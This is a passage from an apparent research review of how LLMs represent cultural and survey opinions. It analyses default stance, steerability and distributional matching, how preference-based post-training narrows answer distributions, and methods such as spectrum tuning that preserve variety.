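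Pooling groups can also hide changes in accuracy. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, asked two small open models 31 World Values Survey questions, with and without a description of each American respondent. Adding the descriptions barely changed the share of Llama-2-13B's answers that matched the respondents' own, which went from 37.0% to 36.6%. The share rose from 34.7% to 36.6% for people on low incomes and fell from 37.9% to 36.7% for the much larger medium-income group. Neither group's change was statistically significant, so the result only illustrates how opposite changes can leave the total nearly flat.

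*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that models reproduce a group's overall spread of answers much more easily than they predict what individuals said.

### The weighted-sum argument

People's answers do add up, however, and this is the basis of the best argument for a link. If w_g is group g's share of the population, then

H = Σ w_g H_g.

In the example, 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.50. The groups have to cover everyone without overlapping. Countries of residence qualify, but women, Muslims and people over 60 do not, because one person can belong to all three.

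A model that answers correctly for every group might then be expected to have a default that matches the population. That follows if three premises hold:

- **Right answers:** P_g = H_g for every group.
- **Right weights:** the weight v_g that the model implicitly gives each group equals w_g.
- **Mixture:** when the prompt names no group, the model answers as a weighted mixture of its group answers, so P_0 = Σ v_g P_g.

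The argument is valid, and a good steerability study provides evidence for right answers. It usually provides none for the other two premises.

A model that answers perfectly for both countries can still have an inaccurate default if it weights them wrongly. If it gives X a weight of 0.9, perhaps because X produced most of its training text, its default is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.74, which is 0.24 above the population's 0.50. Equal weights can also mislead, because the result depends on how someone divides the population into groups. If X is split into two regions with identical opinions and all three groups count equally, the total rises from 0.50 to 0.60 even though nobody's opinion has changed.

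The Faithful model breaks the mixture premise, because its default is 100% and a weighted average of 80% and 20% has to lie between them. The other three models satisfy the mixture premise with the right weights but do not give the right answers. The argument therefore doesn't work in reverse, since even when a model is a mixture, a correct total does not determine the parts.

The triangle inequality shows how much each premise contributes when none holds exactly:

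TV(P_0, H) ≤ Σ w_g TV(P_g, H_g) + TV(v, w) + TV(P_0, Σ v_g P_g).

The three terms on the right are the average error in the group answers, the error in the weights, and the gap between the default and the mixture. A steerability study measures only the error in the group answers. For the Faithful model that error is zero, and the gap between the default and the mixture accounts for the whole distance of 0.50.

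### Why training does not guarantee a mixture

A language model computes its answer to a prompt that names country X separately from its answer to a prompt that names no country. The rules of probability do constrain what happens after a single prompt. If the model writes a country's name before answering, its overall chance of saying yes is the average of its chances after each country it might write, weighted by how likely it is to write that country. But its chance of saying yes can differ from that average if it answers without first naming a country.

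The usual training objectives don't penalise a default answer that differs from the weighted sum of the group answers. Next-token prediction scores each continuation in its own context, and people who rate an assistant's replies normally judge each reply against its own prompt. They may prefer a cautious summary when the prompt names no country and a definite answer when it names one. Training also changes the effects of personas unevenly, as *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found in several open models.

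A developer could add such a penalty. The research organisation LawZero includes a penalty for inconsistent probabilities in Scientist AI, its design for a system that estimates probabilities rather than pursuing goals. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether seven current models are consistent without that penalty. A typical problem listed some news sources' past records and their reports on a claim. In separate conversations, the model estimated the probability that the claim was true, the probability that one source was careful, and the probability that the claim was true in each of two cases, if that source was careful and if it was careless. The direct estimate should equal the sum of the two conditional estimates, each weighted by the probability of its condition.

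For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two differed by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Haiku 5.5 had larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. The best current models therefore nearly satisfy the sum when they estimate probabilities from evidence. This is encouraging for anyone asking them what percentage of a population would say yes. It has little bearing on the default, because a model that says what it would choose is not estimating anyone's opinion, and it could answer yes every time even if its estimates were perfectly consistent.

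Researchers can also build the mixture outside the model. *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation* (2025) has the model answer as several personas and learns how to weight them for each input. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* samples real survey respondents, describes each one's values to the model and averages the answers. The result is a mixture by construction, with weights taken from the survey. The averages came closer to people's than when the prompt only named the country, with the largest gains for countries such as Ghana. However, the answers varied less than people's until the researchers applied a separate correction, so closer averages did not ensure realistic variation.

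### Do persona answers add up to the default?

Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, tested this directly. They put two questions from a 2020 American election survey to GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1, first with no persona and then with personas of increasing detail. The simplest personas specified only sex, and the most detailed specified sex, race, education and religion, in 395 combinations. They took the probability of each answer and combined the groups using the survey's population weights.

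When asked about abortion with no persona, or with personas that left out religion, GPT-4 and the largest Llama mostly chose the option that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion, as about half of the respondents did. When the personas included religion, the most common answer overall became that the law should permit abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life, which fewer than a quarter of respondents had chosen.

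On immigration, the totals agreed much better, but mainly because the three larger models gave nearly the same answer for almost every persona. The Even model would pass this test for the same reason. Agreement between the default and the sum is informative only if the group answers differ.

The abortion result rules out a mixture with the population's true group weights. In principle, GPT-4's default could still be a mixture that gives non-religious people far too much weight. Testing that would take many questions, since a real population has the same group weights on all of them. If the group weights can change from one question to the next, almost any default between the groups' answers counts as a mixture, and the premise predicts very little.

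*When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) provides an indirect test, using six open models and four surveys from the United States and Germany. The researchers asked the models each question once per respondent with a persona based on that person, and the same number of times with no persona (the default). If the two sets of answers had the same distribution, they would be equally far from the real responses. The persona answers were closer on average for all six methods of choosing the persona attributes, so the distributions differed. The persona answers also did better on questions that divided people than on questions where most agreed, while the default answers did better where most agreed.

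*Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) compared the spread of LLM and human answers on a six-item psychological scale. The average entropy was 1.24 bits with no persona, 2.01 with personas conditioned on one other questionnaire, and 2.20 for people. Distributions with such different entropies cannot be the same, so here too the default answers did not match the persona answers combined.

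Both results are expected if the default is a single favoured answer rather than a blend. All three studies are evidence against the mixture premise for the models they tested. None of them tested a leading commercial assistant from 2026, and none summed across countries, which is the sum that matters most for claims about cultural bias.

### Base models as mixtures of authors

The mixture premise is more plausible for base models. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, make the best case for it. Text on the internet comes from many people, and the training data seldom states who is writing. The probability that a conversation c continues with an utterance u is therefore

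p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz,

where z stands for everything about the speaker that affects what they say. A base model learns to approximate the left-hand side. With little in the text to identify the speaker, it should produce the variety of many speakers, and adding a clue should narrow the range.

Kang and colleagues compared seven base models with their post-trained versions on conversations from five sources, including Reddit and chats with AI systems. The base models gave human replies about the same probability as their own, while the post-trained versions gave their own replies far higher probability than human ones. This is good evidence that base models capture how varied people's writing is, and Kang and colleagues argue that post-trained models are no longer simple mixtures of human speakers.

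Even an ideal base model would not satisfy the weighted-sum argument. The weights, p(z | c), describe who tends to write text like c rather than how common each group is in the population. Kang and colleagues have to assume that the training text is representative before they can equate its distribution with people's. The group answers have a similar problem, since people who mention in writing that they come from X are unlikely to be a random sample of X. For example, someone who mentions their nationality is often writing for foreigners.

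Survey questions also seem to be a poor way to bring out the mixture of authors. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models. The models tended to favour whichever answer was labelled A. When the researchers averaged over different orders of the options, the base models' answers were close to an even split. One question asked whether the respondent had given birth in the past 12 months, and a mixture of authors should mostly answer no, as most people do.

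These models are old, and lettered options may be an unnatural format for a model that has only learned to continue text. But *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), which compares models' judgements with those of people who label data, found much the same spread in newer base models. Their entropy averaged 0.919 of the maximum, compared with 0.274 for post-trained models. An almost even spread can look like success. *SimBench* (2025) found that base models come closest to people on the questions where people disagree most. A model that reproduced a mixture of authors would show this pattern, but so would one that answered almost at random.

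### The shared-knowledge objection

A critic could accept all of this and still expect a model that succeeds on one target to be more likely to succeed on the others. A model that has learned a lot about a country's opinions has the knowledge it needs to answer as people there would, to match the distribution of their opinions, and to avoid a default that ignores them. Success on one target would then be evidence that the model has the knowledge it needs for the others.

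In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked four models 101 World Values Survey questions in several ways and compared the answers with those of people in 13 countries. The table shows the average distance from people's answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The default is the model's answer in English with no country named.

| Model | Default | Answering as a person from the country | Predicting such a person's answer |
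|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.311 | 0.291 | 0.293 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.317 | 0.297 | 0.283 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.344 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.368 | 0.309 | 0.291 |

The two models whose default answers were closest to people's own were also the closest when they answered as a person from the country, which fits the objection. But the models rank differently on prediction, which is the nearest thing here to a measure of knowledge. GPT-5.4 predicted people's answers best but was the least accurate when role-playing, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the closest default answers and the least accurate predictions.

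The default and role-play columns may also be similar because naming a country moved the answers only part of the way, so a model whose default was already close had an advantage. With four models and such small differences, neither explanation is secure. The distances also include some unavoidable error, because each model gave a single answer to questions that divide people.

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, larger post-trained models agreed better with human annotators, with a correlation of 0.85 between alignment and the logarithm of model size. They were not more steerable, although they should have been if success on every target depended mainly on general knowledge. Adding a demographic profile helped five of the 12 post-trained models, left two unchanged and made five worse. A model that already agrees with people has less room to improve, which may explain some of the small gains but not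 the losses.

The objection is strongest for steerability, because a model can't match several very different publics on many questions by guessing, so it must have learned something about each. It is weakest for the default, because when a question splits the population evenly, a model that has learned nothing about either country can match the total by hedging, as the Even model does. Learning about a population also isn't enough to produce the right spread of answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that asking a model for percentages gave less than half the error of pooling the answers it gave as different personas.

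### How much one result should raise confidence in another

A result is evidence for a claim to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of models have a default that matches the population. If 60% of those models and 40% of the others pass a steerability test, then passing is only weak evidence that a model's default matches the population, because it raises the probability from 20% to 27%. If half of each group pass, the probability stays at 20% and the test provides no evidence.

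An unmodified model's steerability is probably weak evidence that its default behaviour is good, because both may draw on the same knowledge. A method's success at steering a model can be no evidence of a good default, because a new prompt or steering vector doesn't change how the model behaves without it. Retraining may improve or worsen the default, and the steerability score doesn't show which.

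A default that matches the population's answers is even weaker evidence of steerability when opinion is evenly divided, because a model that merely hedges would match too. It is slightly stronger evidence when opinion is lopsided. If 90% of people say yes and the model says yes 90% of the time, hedging doesn't explain the match, though the model may have learned only the overall figure and nothing about the groups within the population.

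A model that favours the wrong answer for a group cannot match the group's spread of answers exactly, so favouring the right one is some evidence of a match. But post-trained models so often concentrate on one option that modal collapse remains quite likely even in a model that passes this test. A good pooled score is also limited evidence. When the four models in Wedgwood and colleagues' study answered as a person from the country, all of them moved closer to people's answers on average, so a complete reversal is an unlikely explanation for a good pooled score. Flattening and caricature remain likely explanations, because simulated survey respondents often show them.

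Failure on one target can be more informative about another than success is. If a model's stated percentages for a country are badly wrong, it will probably also fail when asked to answer as people there would, because both tasks need information it lacks. A poor default does not predict the same failure, since the Faithful model has the worst default of the four and is the only one that answers correctly for both countries.

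## What post-training does to each target

Post-training changes a model's weights, so it can alter the model's default stance, its steerability and the spread of its answers all at once. Much of post-training trains the model on people's preferences between responses. The mathematics of that step shows how a small majority among those people can become near-unanimity in the model's answers.

### From raters' choices to the model's answers

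Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Developers then show raters two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They pool the choices, so the training data show how many raters preferred a response but usually not who the raters were.

A separate reward model learns from these comparisons to give every response y to a prompt x a score, r(x, y). The standard assumption is that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one response to the other:

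share preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)])).

If 60% of raters prefer A, the gap that fits is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to the one it started as, π_ref, because it could otherwise learn to write strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. For each prompt, training tries to maximise

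average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the trained model from the starting one, and β is the weight of the penalty. If the model could adopt any distribution at all, the best one would be

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

rescaled to add up to 1. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same optimum but fits the model to the comparisons without a separate reward model. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the same formula with β defined the other way up, so their β of 20 is 0.05 here.

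With only two possible answers, the formula becomes a rule about odds:

new odds = starting odds × (raters' odds)^(1/β).

If the starting model outputs A 60% of the time and 60% of raters prefer A, both odds are 1.5. With β = 1, the new odds are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, and the model outputs A about 69% of the time. With β = 0.1, the raters' odds are raised to the tenth power. The new odds are 1.5 × 1.5¹⁰, or about 86 to 1, and the model outputs A about 99% of the time.

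| Starting share of A | Raters who prefer A | Share of A at β = 1 | Share of A at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 99% |
| 60% | 51% | 61% | 69% |
| 30% | 60% | 39% | 96% |

In the first row, the model matches the raters exactly before training, but after training its total variation distance from them is 0.09 or 0.39, depending on β. Training reproduces the raters' 60–40 split only in special cases, such as when β is 1 and the starting model has no preference. In the third row, the default stance also changes sides if the penalty is weak enough.

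### Preferences between responses are not opinions

Raters may prefer a response that doesn't state their own view. Suppose 40% of raters like "yes" best, 40% like "no" best, and 20% like a reply that gives both sides, and that those who like "yes" or "no" best would all rather read both sides than the opposing answer. Then 60% of raters prefer the balanced reply to "yes", and 60% prefer it to "no". If the starting model gives the balanced reply 10% of the time and splits the rest evenly between "yes" and "no", training with β = 0.1 raises the balanced reply's share to about 86%, so the default becomes a reply that only 20% of raters like best, though none like it least.

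The objective has a separate optimum for each prompt, so this calculation does not cover answers to prompts that name a culture. Training on one prompt will probably affect the answers to others, but the formula does not determine the direction of the effect.

Including requests for a named country's view in the training data would help with steerability, provided the raters know what people there think. It would not by itself make the model's answers match the distribution of views in that country. Suppose 70% of people in a country say yes to a question. Before this training, a model asked to answer as they would also says yes 70% of the time, and 70% of raters prefer yes. With β = 0.1, the trained model says yes more than 99.9% of the time, so the minority answer almost disappears.

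### Training towards one side

Commercial post-training combines many aims, so it is hard to trace a change in behaviour to one of them. Dierking and colleagues therefore trained models on a single, deliberately one-sided signal. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Each decision has two possible actions, one for each end of a dimension from Hofstede's framework.

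They trained a separate copy of each model towards each end of each dimension, then tested each copy on new questions. They first asked it to choose without naming a perspective, then told it to choose from the perspective of each end in turn. They also asked which action matched a description of each end, to test whether it could still recognise the view it was supposed to adopt. The table gives the averages for Llama-3.1 after supervised fine-tuning, and after a further round of training on the recognition questions alone.

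| Share of new questions | Before | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default favours the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions towards both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The last two columns are the best experimental evidence that steerability can differ even when the default stance is nearly the same. Two versions of the same model have similarly one-sided defaults, but one ignores instructions to take the other side, while the other almost always follows them. The recovery in steerability may be partly due to the wording, because the recognition prompts closely resembled the steering prompts.

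The 0.9% figure also understates how much of the other view remains. A judge model rated free-form answers from models told to take the untrained side, on a scale where 4 is balanced and 7 is full agreement with that side. The average fell from 6.28 to 5.12, so the answers still favoured the side the prompt asked for.

Training on preferences had similar effects, but the effect on steerability depended on the strength of the penalty. With DPO, GPT-4.1 mini's default moved almost entirely to the trained side at every penalty strength. Its steerability stayed above 80% with the heaviest penalty (β = 2) but fell below 25% with the lightest (β = 0.05). A developer who checked only the default would have seen little difference between these models.

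The team imitated disagreement among raters by reversing the preferred answer on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions. With 25% reversed, the reward model still favoured the majority's side on nearly all questions. At the lightest penalty, the trained model's default favoured that side on 92% of new questions when the labels were unanimous, 93% when 25% were reversed, and 70% when 45% were reversed.

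This fits the prediction that training amplifies majorities, but is an imperfect test of the formula. The percentages count questions on which one side is more likely, so they don't show how the model spreads its probability on each question. Reversing whole questions also differs from having raters disagree about every question, because the reward model can learn the general rule and treat the reversals as mistakes. Dierking and colleagues also point out that companies don't train the assistants they release on a one-sided signal.

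### Before and after, compared with people

The usual test for models that companies have released is to compare a base model with its post-trained version. Sorensen and colleagues did this in the 2024 paper that defined the three kinds of pluralism. They used GlobalOpinionQA and a 120-question personality test, and averaged over five prompts. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon distance between the models' answers and people's answers, before and after post-training.

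| Model | Japan | United States | Germany | Personality test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.47 → 0.57 | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.46 → 0.57 | 0.37 → 0.51 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.40 → 0.55 | 0.37 → 0.53 | 0.39 → 0.55 | 0.42 → 0.46 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.33 → 0.51 | 0.36 → 0.52 | 0.35 → 0.51 | 0.29 → 0.56 |
| GPT-3 | 0.42 → 0.43 | 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.40 → 0.49 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

After post-training, the distance between the models' answers and people's answers grew in every comparison except GPT-3 on the personality test, where the researchers could not confirm that the two models were the same model before and after post-training. The distance between Japanese and American answers is 0.26, and the post-trained Llama and Gemma models were about twice that far from either public.

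These models were also about equally far from all three countries before and after post-training. That suggests the change had much more to do with the spread of their answers than with which country's views they favoured, which fits the fall in entropy that Sorensen and colleagues also found. text-davinci-003's modal collapse on American questions is an extreme case of this narrowing.

Newer models show the same pattern on a different kind of data. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how much probability models gave to each response a participant made. Post-trained models did worse than their base models in almost every comparison, whether the post-training was for following instructions, reasoning or processing images. The gap has grown over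 successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, though even 0.16 is small by the usual conventions.

Binz and colleagues found that the post-trained models' most likely answers also matched people's less often. Overconfidence alone would explain a gap in probabilities but not this result, because it would leave the model's most likely answer unchanged. Post-training therefore seems to change which answers a model favours as well as how strongly it favours them. Most of these experiments involve tasks like recognising words or making decisions, so they are only indirect evidence about cultural values.

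*SimBench*, which covers 20 datasets of human behaviour, found that among models with more than 10 billion parameters, instruction-tuned versions predicted people's answers better than base models did. This may not contradict the findings above, because *SimBench* used the base models' token probabilities but the percentages that tuned models stated when asked. The tuned models' own answers may still vary far less than people's.

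The benefit also depended on how much people agreed. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points out of 100 on questions where people were nearly unanimous, made no difference when the entropy of their answers reached about 0.8 of its maximum, and lowered the score beyond that. The researchers estimated that tuning lowered the score by 1.74 points by narrowing the predicted distributions and raised it by 6.46 points in other ways, probably through better instruction-following. On a benchmark with more divisive questions, the same models could score lower overall after tuning.

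### Many answers or one longer answer

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that, for the most part, each answer contains more after post-training. If so, the narrower range of answers might not matter much. They asked Llama 2 7B and its chat version 434 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether a pay gap is a myth, and sampled five answers to each. Another model sorted the answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other".

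The base model mostly answered yes or no, and its answers to the same question often differed. The chat model mostly gave both sides, and did so consistently. Its answers averaged 412 words, compared with 37 for the base model, and a single answer often covered the useful content of several base-model answers. On a second set of open-ended questions, most of what the chat model left out was material the judge model had rated unhelpful.

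This evidence suggests that post-training replaced variety between answers (distributional pluralism) with variety within each answer (Overton pluralism). The balanced-reply example shows how pooled preferences could produce this change. Lake and colleagues also found that the base model could write answers much like the chat model's if its prompt contained examples and a summary of the desired reply. That result would be expected if post-training mainly makes some of the base model's possible responses more likely.

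The result is compatible with the survey findings because multiple-choice questions rarely offer "both" as an option. A model that would normally describe each side has to pick one, and it tends to pick the same one every time. The chat model may well represent more views than the base model did for someone asking for information, but it represents fewer for a researcher simulating a population, since few people answer a pollster by summarizing the debate.

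GPT-4 judged helpfulness, which is one reason for caution. It is itself a post-trained assistant, so it may have marked down a blunt, one-sided opinion for not sounding like an assistant's reply, even if many people hold that opinion. Lake and colleagues found no sign that post-training suppressed particular viewpoints, but they warn against extending this finding to other cultures, whose views may already be missing from the base model.

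More than one training method can reduce variety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where Does Output Diversity Collapse in Post-Training?*, compared two lines of models, Think and Instruct, that went through the same three stages. Think lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning, and Instruct lost most of its variety during DPO. They suggest that the effect of fine-tuning depends on how broad its data are, so knowing that a developer used DPO or RLHF is not enough to predict the result.

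### Steering by instruction and steering by examples

Studies differ on whether post-training improves steerability. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) told models to write statements as a person with a given demographic trait and opinion, such as a political liberal who supports higher military spending. GPT-4 then judged whether each statement supported the opinion in the prompt.

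Models with supervised fine-tuning succeeded 81.1% of the time, those with DPO 87.8% and those with RLHF 90.3%. The statements also became more alike. Among the largest open models, the average distance in meaning between two statements for the same persona was 0.535 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.478 after DPO and 0.415 after RLHF.

The study compares kinds of post-training and includes no base models, so it does not show that post-training as a whole improves steerability. The RLHF models also had different training data from the others. RLHF improved steerability more for opinions more common among liberals and women than for those more common among conservatives and men. Models were 9.7% less likely to express an opinion when it was unusual for the demographic group, and sometimes gave the group's stereotypical view instead.

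Liu, Diab and Fried also checked whether a model's default predicts how easily one can steer it. For each pair of opposing opinions, they compared the one a model favoured in a multiple-choice survey with the one it expressed more reliably on request. The two matched 51.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) steered models with examples and reached the opposite conclusion about post-training. A prompt might contain a World Values Survey respondent's answers to several questions, and the model had to predict that person's next answer. The paper compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama models on many such tasks. It tried three prompt formats for the tuned models and kept the best.

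Instruction-tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons, made no significant difference in 33 and raised it in 7 (the published counts add up to 75). Two of the seven gains were in predicting which chatbot replies a person would prefer, which is close to what instruction-tuning trains models to do. The tuned models kept the general ability to use examples. On ordinary tests of knowledge and skill, which also put examples in the prompt, tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2.

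The two kinds of test reward different behaviour. An instruction like the ones Liu, Diab and Fried used contains the answer, so the model only has to express it firmly. Examples leave the answer uncertain, so the model has to infer it without becoming overconfident.

Suppose a respondent's earlier answers imply a 65% chance that she will say yes to the next question. A base model gives yes a probability of 0.65, and a tuned model gives it 0.98. Both pick yes, so both are right 65% of the time. But their average penalty under the logarithmic loss used in training is 0.65 for the base model and 1.38 for the tuned one. Now suppose the prompt says to argue for yes. Putting nearly all the probability on one answer, which raised the tuned model's penalty before, now helps it, because it argues for yes 98% of the time, compared with perhaps 80% for the base model, which is worse at following instructions.

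Gemma's results on the World Values Survey are similar. Instruction-tuning lowered accuracy only from 42.1% to 40.4%, but raised the loss from 1.50 to 4.10.

A strong starting preference can also lower accuracy. If each example doubles the odds in favour of the less expected answer, a model that starts at 60 to 40 against it will switch after one example, while a model that starts at 99 to 1 against it needs seven. *Spectrum Tuning* suggests strong starting preferences as one explanation, along with too much training on questions that have a single right answer, but does not test these explanations.

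Post-training does not always make a model easier to steer with instructions, as Dierking and colleagues showed with models that had learned only to pick one side. General instruction-tuning, by contrast, includes a lot of practice in following prompts. The behaviour a model is trained on therefore probably matters more than whether it has had post-training at all.

Cultural claims depend on whether a model can be steered to a group's views, which neither test quite measures. Liu, Diab and Fried measured how well models follow a stated opinion, which requires no knowledge of what any group thinks. *Spectrum Tuning* used real people's answers, but mostly those of individuals rather than groups. A model could do well on both tests and still misjudge what Egyptians think when the prompt gives only the country's name.

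### Post-training that preserves variety

Spectrum tuning, the method that gives the paper its name, replaces the usual post-training with practice at fitting distributions. The researchers drew on more than 40 sources, including surveys, individual preferences, creative texts and random draws, to make more than 90 tasks. They kept some of the sources aside for testing. Training starts from a base model and works as follows:

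1. Take a task, such as predicting one person's survey answers, and write its description followed by many examples in random order. Leave out the description a fifth of the time.
2. Have the model predict each output in turn, using the description and the examples before it.
3. Compute the cross-entropy loss on the outputs only, ignoring the descriptions and questions.
4. Go through the data once, so that the model has little chance to memorise particular answers.

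When the model has only the description, it does best by spreading its probability over all the plausible outputs. As it sees more examples, it does best by narrowing that spread only as far as they justify. The same loss therefore rewards both distribution matching and steering by examples. In the following results on new tasks, lower divergence and higher accuracy are better.

| Model | Measure | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
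|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Divergence, GlobalOpinionQA | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | Divergence, GlobalOpinionQA | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Divergence, GlobalOpinionQA | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Accuracy, World Values Survey | 42.1% | 40.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | Accuracy, World Values Survey | 41.1% | 40.6% | 44.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy, World Values Survey | 41.6% | 39.4% | 41.7% |

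Across seven datasets and three models, spectrum tuning matched people or other target distributions better than the base model in 10 of 21 cases, about equally well in 10 and worse in one. Most of its advantage over ordinary instruction-tuning therefore comes from avoiding the harm instruction-tuning does to distribution matching, rather than from improving on the base model. Spectrum-tuned models are easier to use than base models because they put over 90% of their probability on valid answers, while base models put about 50%. But a company could not simply substitute one for its assistant, because their general abilities are only about as good as a base model's and they often miss precise requests, such as a reply in five words.

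Dierking and colleagues propose keeping ordinary preference training and adding a penalty when the model's mix of views strays from a target that the developer sets. At the optimum, the share of responses expressing view s is

p(s) ∝ p_pref(s)^(1−α) · q(s)^α,

where p_pref is the mix that preference training alone would produce, q is the target, and α, between 0 and 1, grows with the strength of the new penalty. The relative frequency of responses that express the same view doesn't change, so the model can still learn to write each view well.

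The penalty has to be strong to make much difference. In the example where preference training raised answer A from 60% to 99%, if the target is the original 60%, the model still gives answer A 92% of the time with α = 0.5, and 69% of the time even with α = 0.9.

In two small trials with Llama 3 8B, the method moved the mix of views on one cultural dimension closer to its target while the model learned to favour one side of a second dimension. The trials did not include a test of whether the model remained steerable. The penalty applied to the mix over all relevant prompts, rather than to each prompt separately, to save computation. A model could then meet a target of 70% individualist answers, with no variety on any single question, by always giving the individualist answer to 70% of the questions and always giving the collectivist answer to the rest. Dierking and colleagues consider the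 overall mix the more natural target for an assistant, since people rarely need it to change its stance when they repeat a question.

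## How papers blur the three targets

The words "bias", "alignment" and "representation" in an abstract can each refer to any of the three targets, so a reader often has to check the experiment to see which one the researchers measured. Some researchers distinguish the targets, but later papers lose the distinction when they cite the work.

### A country prompt as the remedy for a biased default

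*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, by Yan Tao and colleagues (*PNAS Nexus*, September 2024), is a widely cited study of the culture that models reflect by default. Its abstract reports that five OpenAI models expressed values resembling those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, and that naming a country in the prompt brought the three newest models closer to that country's values in 71% to 81% of cases. It recommends such prompts to reduce cultural bias.

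Tao and colleagues used the same ten survey questions, which define the Inglehart-Welzel map, to measure the bias and test the remedy. To measure the default, they told each model to answer as "an average human being" or something similar, such as a "world citizen". To test the remedy, they told it to answer as someone born and living in each of 107 countries and territories. They set the temperature to zero, averaged each model's position on the map over ten prompt wordings (one for GPT-3), and measured its distance from the country's position. The table gives some of the distances for GPT-4o, the newest of the five models.

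| | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Luxembourg | 0.59 | 2.72 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Average of all 107 | 2.42 | 1.57 |

The distances with no country named describe the default stance, and those with a country named describe steerability. However well the prompt works, a Jordanian who doesn't mention Jordan still gets the default, which is 4.10 units from Jordan's position. The abstract's recommendation is therefore right about the output people get with the prompt, but the team found the bias in the output they get without it.

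The Finnish result is the reverse of the Jordanian one. GPT-4o's default was closer to Finland than to any other country, yet naming Finland moved it at least 2.23 units (2.43 − 0.20) and left it far from Finns. Someone who saw only the default would have expected GPT-4o to represent Finns well.

Tao and colleagues mostly keep the two results apart. They call the country prompt a "control strategy", say that the Western lean appears when the prompt names no cultural identity, and report that the prompt failed to help in 19% to 29% of countries. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) drop the condition about cultural identity and write that the earlier study found the lean "regardless of the cultural context specified in the prompt". Without that condition, a finding about the default reads as a finding that nobody can steer the models. The Jordanian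 result contradicts their description, and so does the improvement for 71% to 81% of countries, which they report correctly in the same paragraph.

Czolgowski and Iyasele also use "bias" in a second sense in their own experiment. They gave three open models 63 personas, each combining a country, sex, age group and level of education, and compared the distribution of answers with that of matching World Values Survey respondents. Their bias score is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, so it measures errors in conditioned answers, not a lean in the default. Training the Polish model Bielik-11B on the five personas it had represented worst reduced the score by 16.8%, but some of the error moved to other personas. The worst-represented personas were elderly Americans before training and elderly Chinese people afterwards. They state in the abstract that the training redistributed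 bias instead of removing it.

The 2024 study's findings about default behaviour have broadly held up. When Nguyen and Ahmad repeated it with 12 models, all ten that they could place on the map fell in its self-expression half. Exact positions are much less reliable. In 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, the variation between repeated runs plus the variation between wordings exceeded the variation between models. This happened for GPT-4o on six of the ten questions. The evidence that defaults lean Western is therefore solid, but the evidence that a model is closest to Finland in particular is weak.

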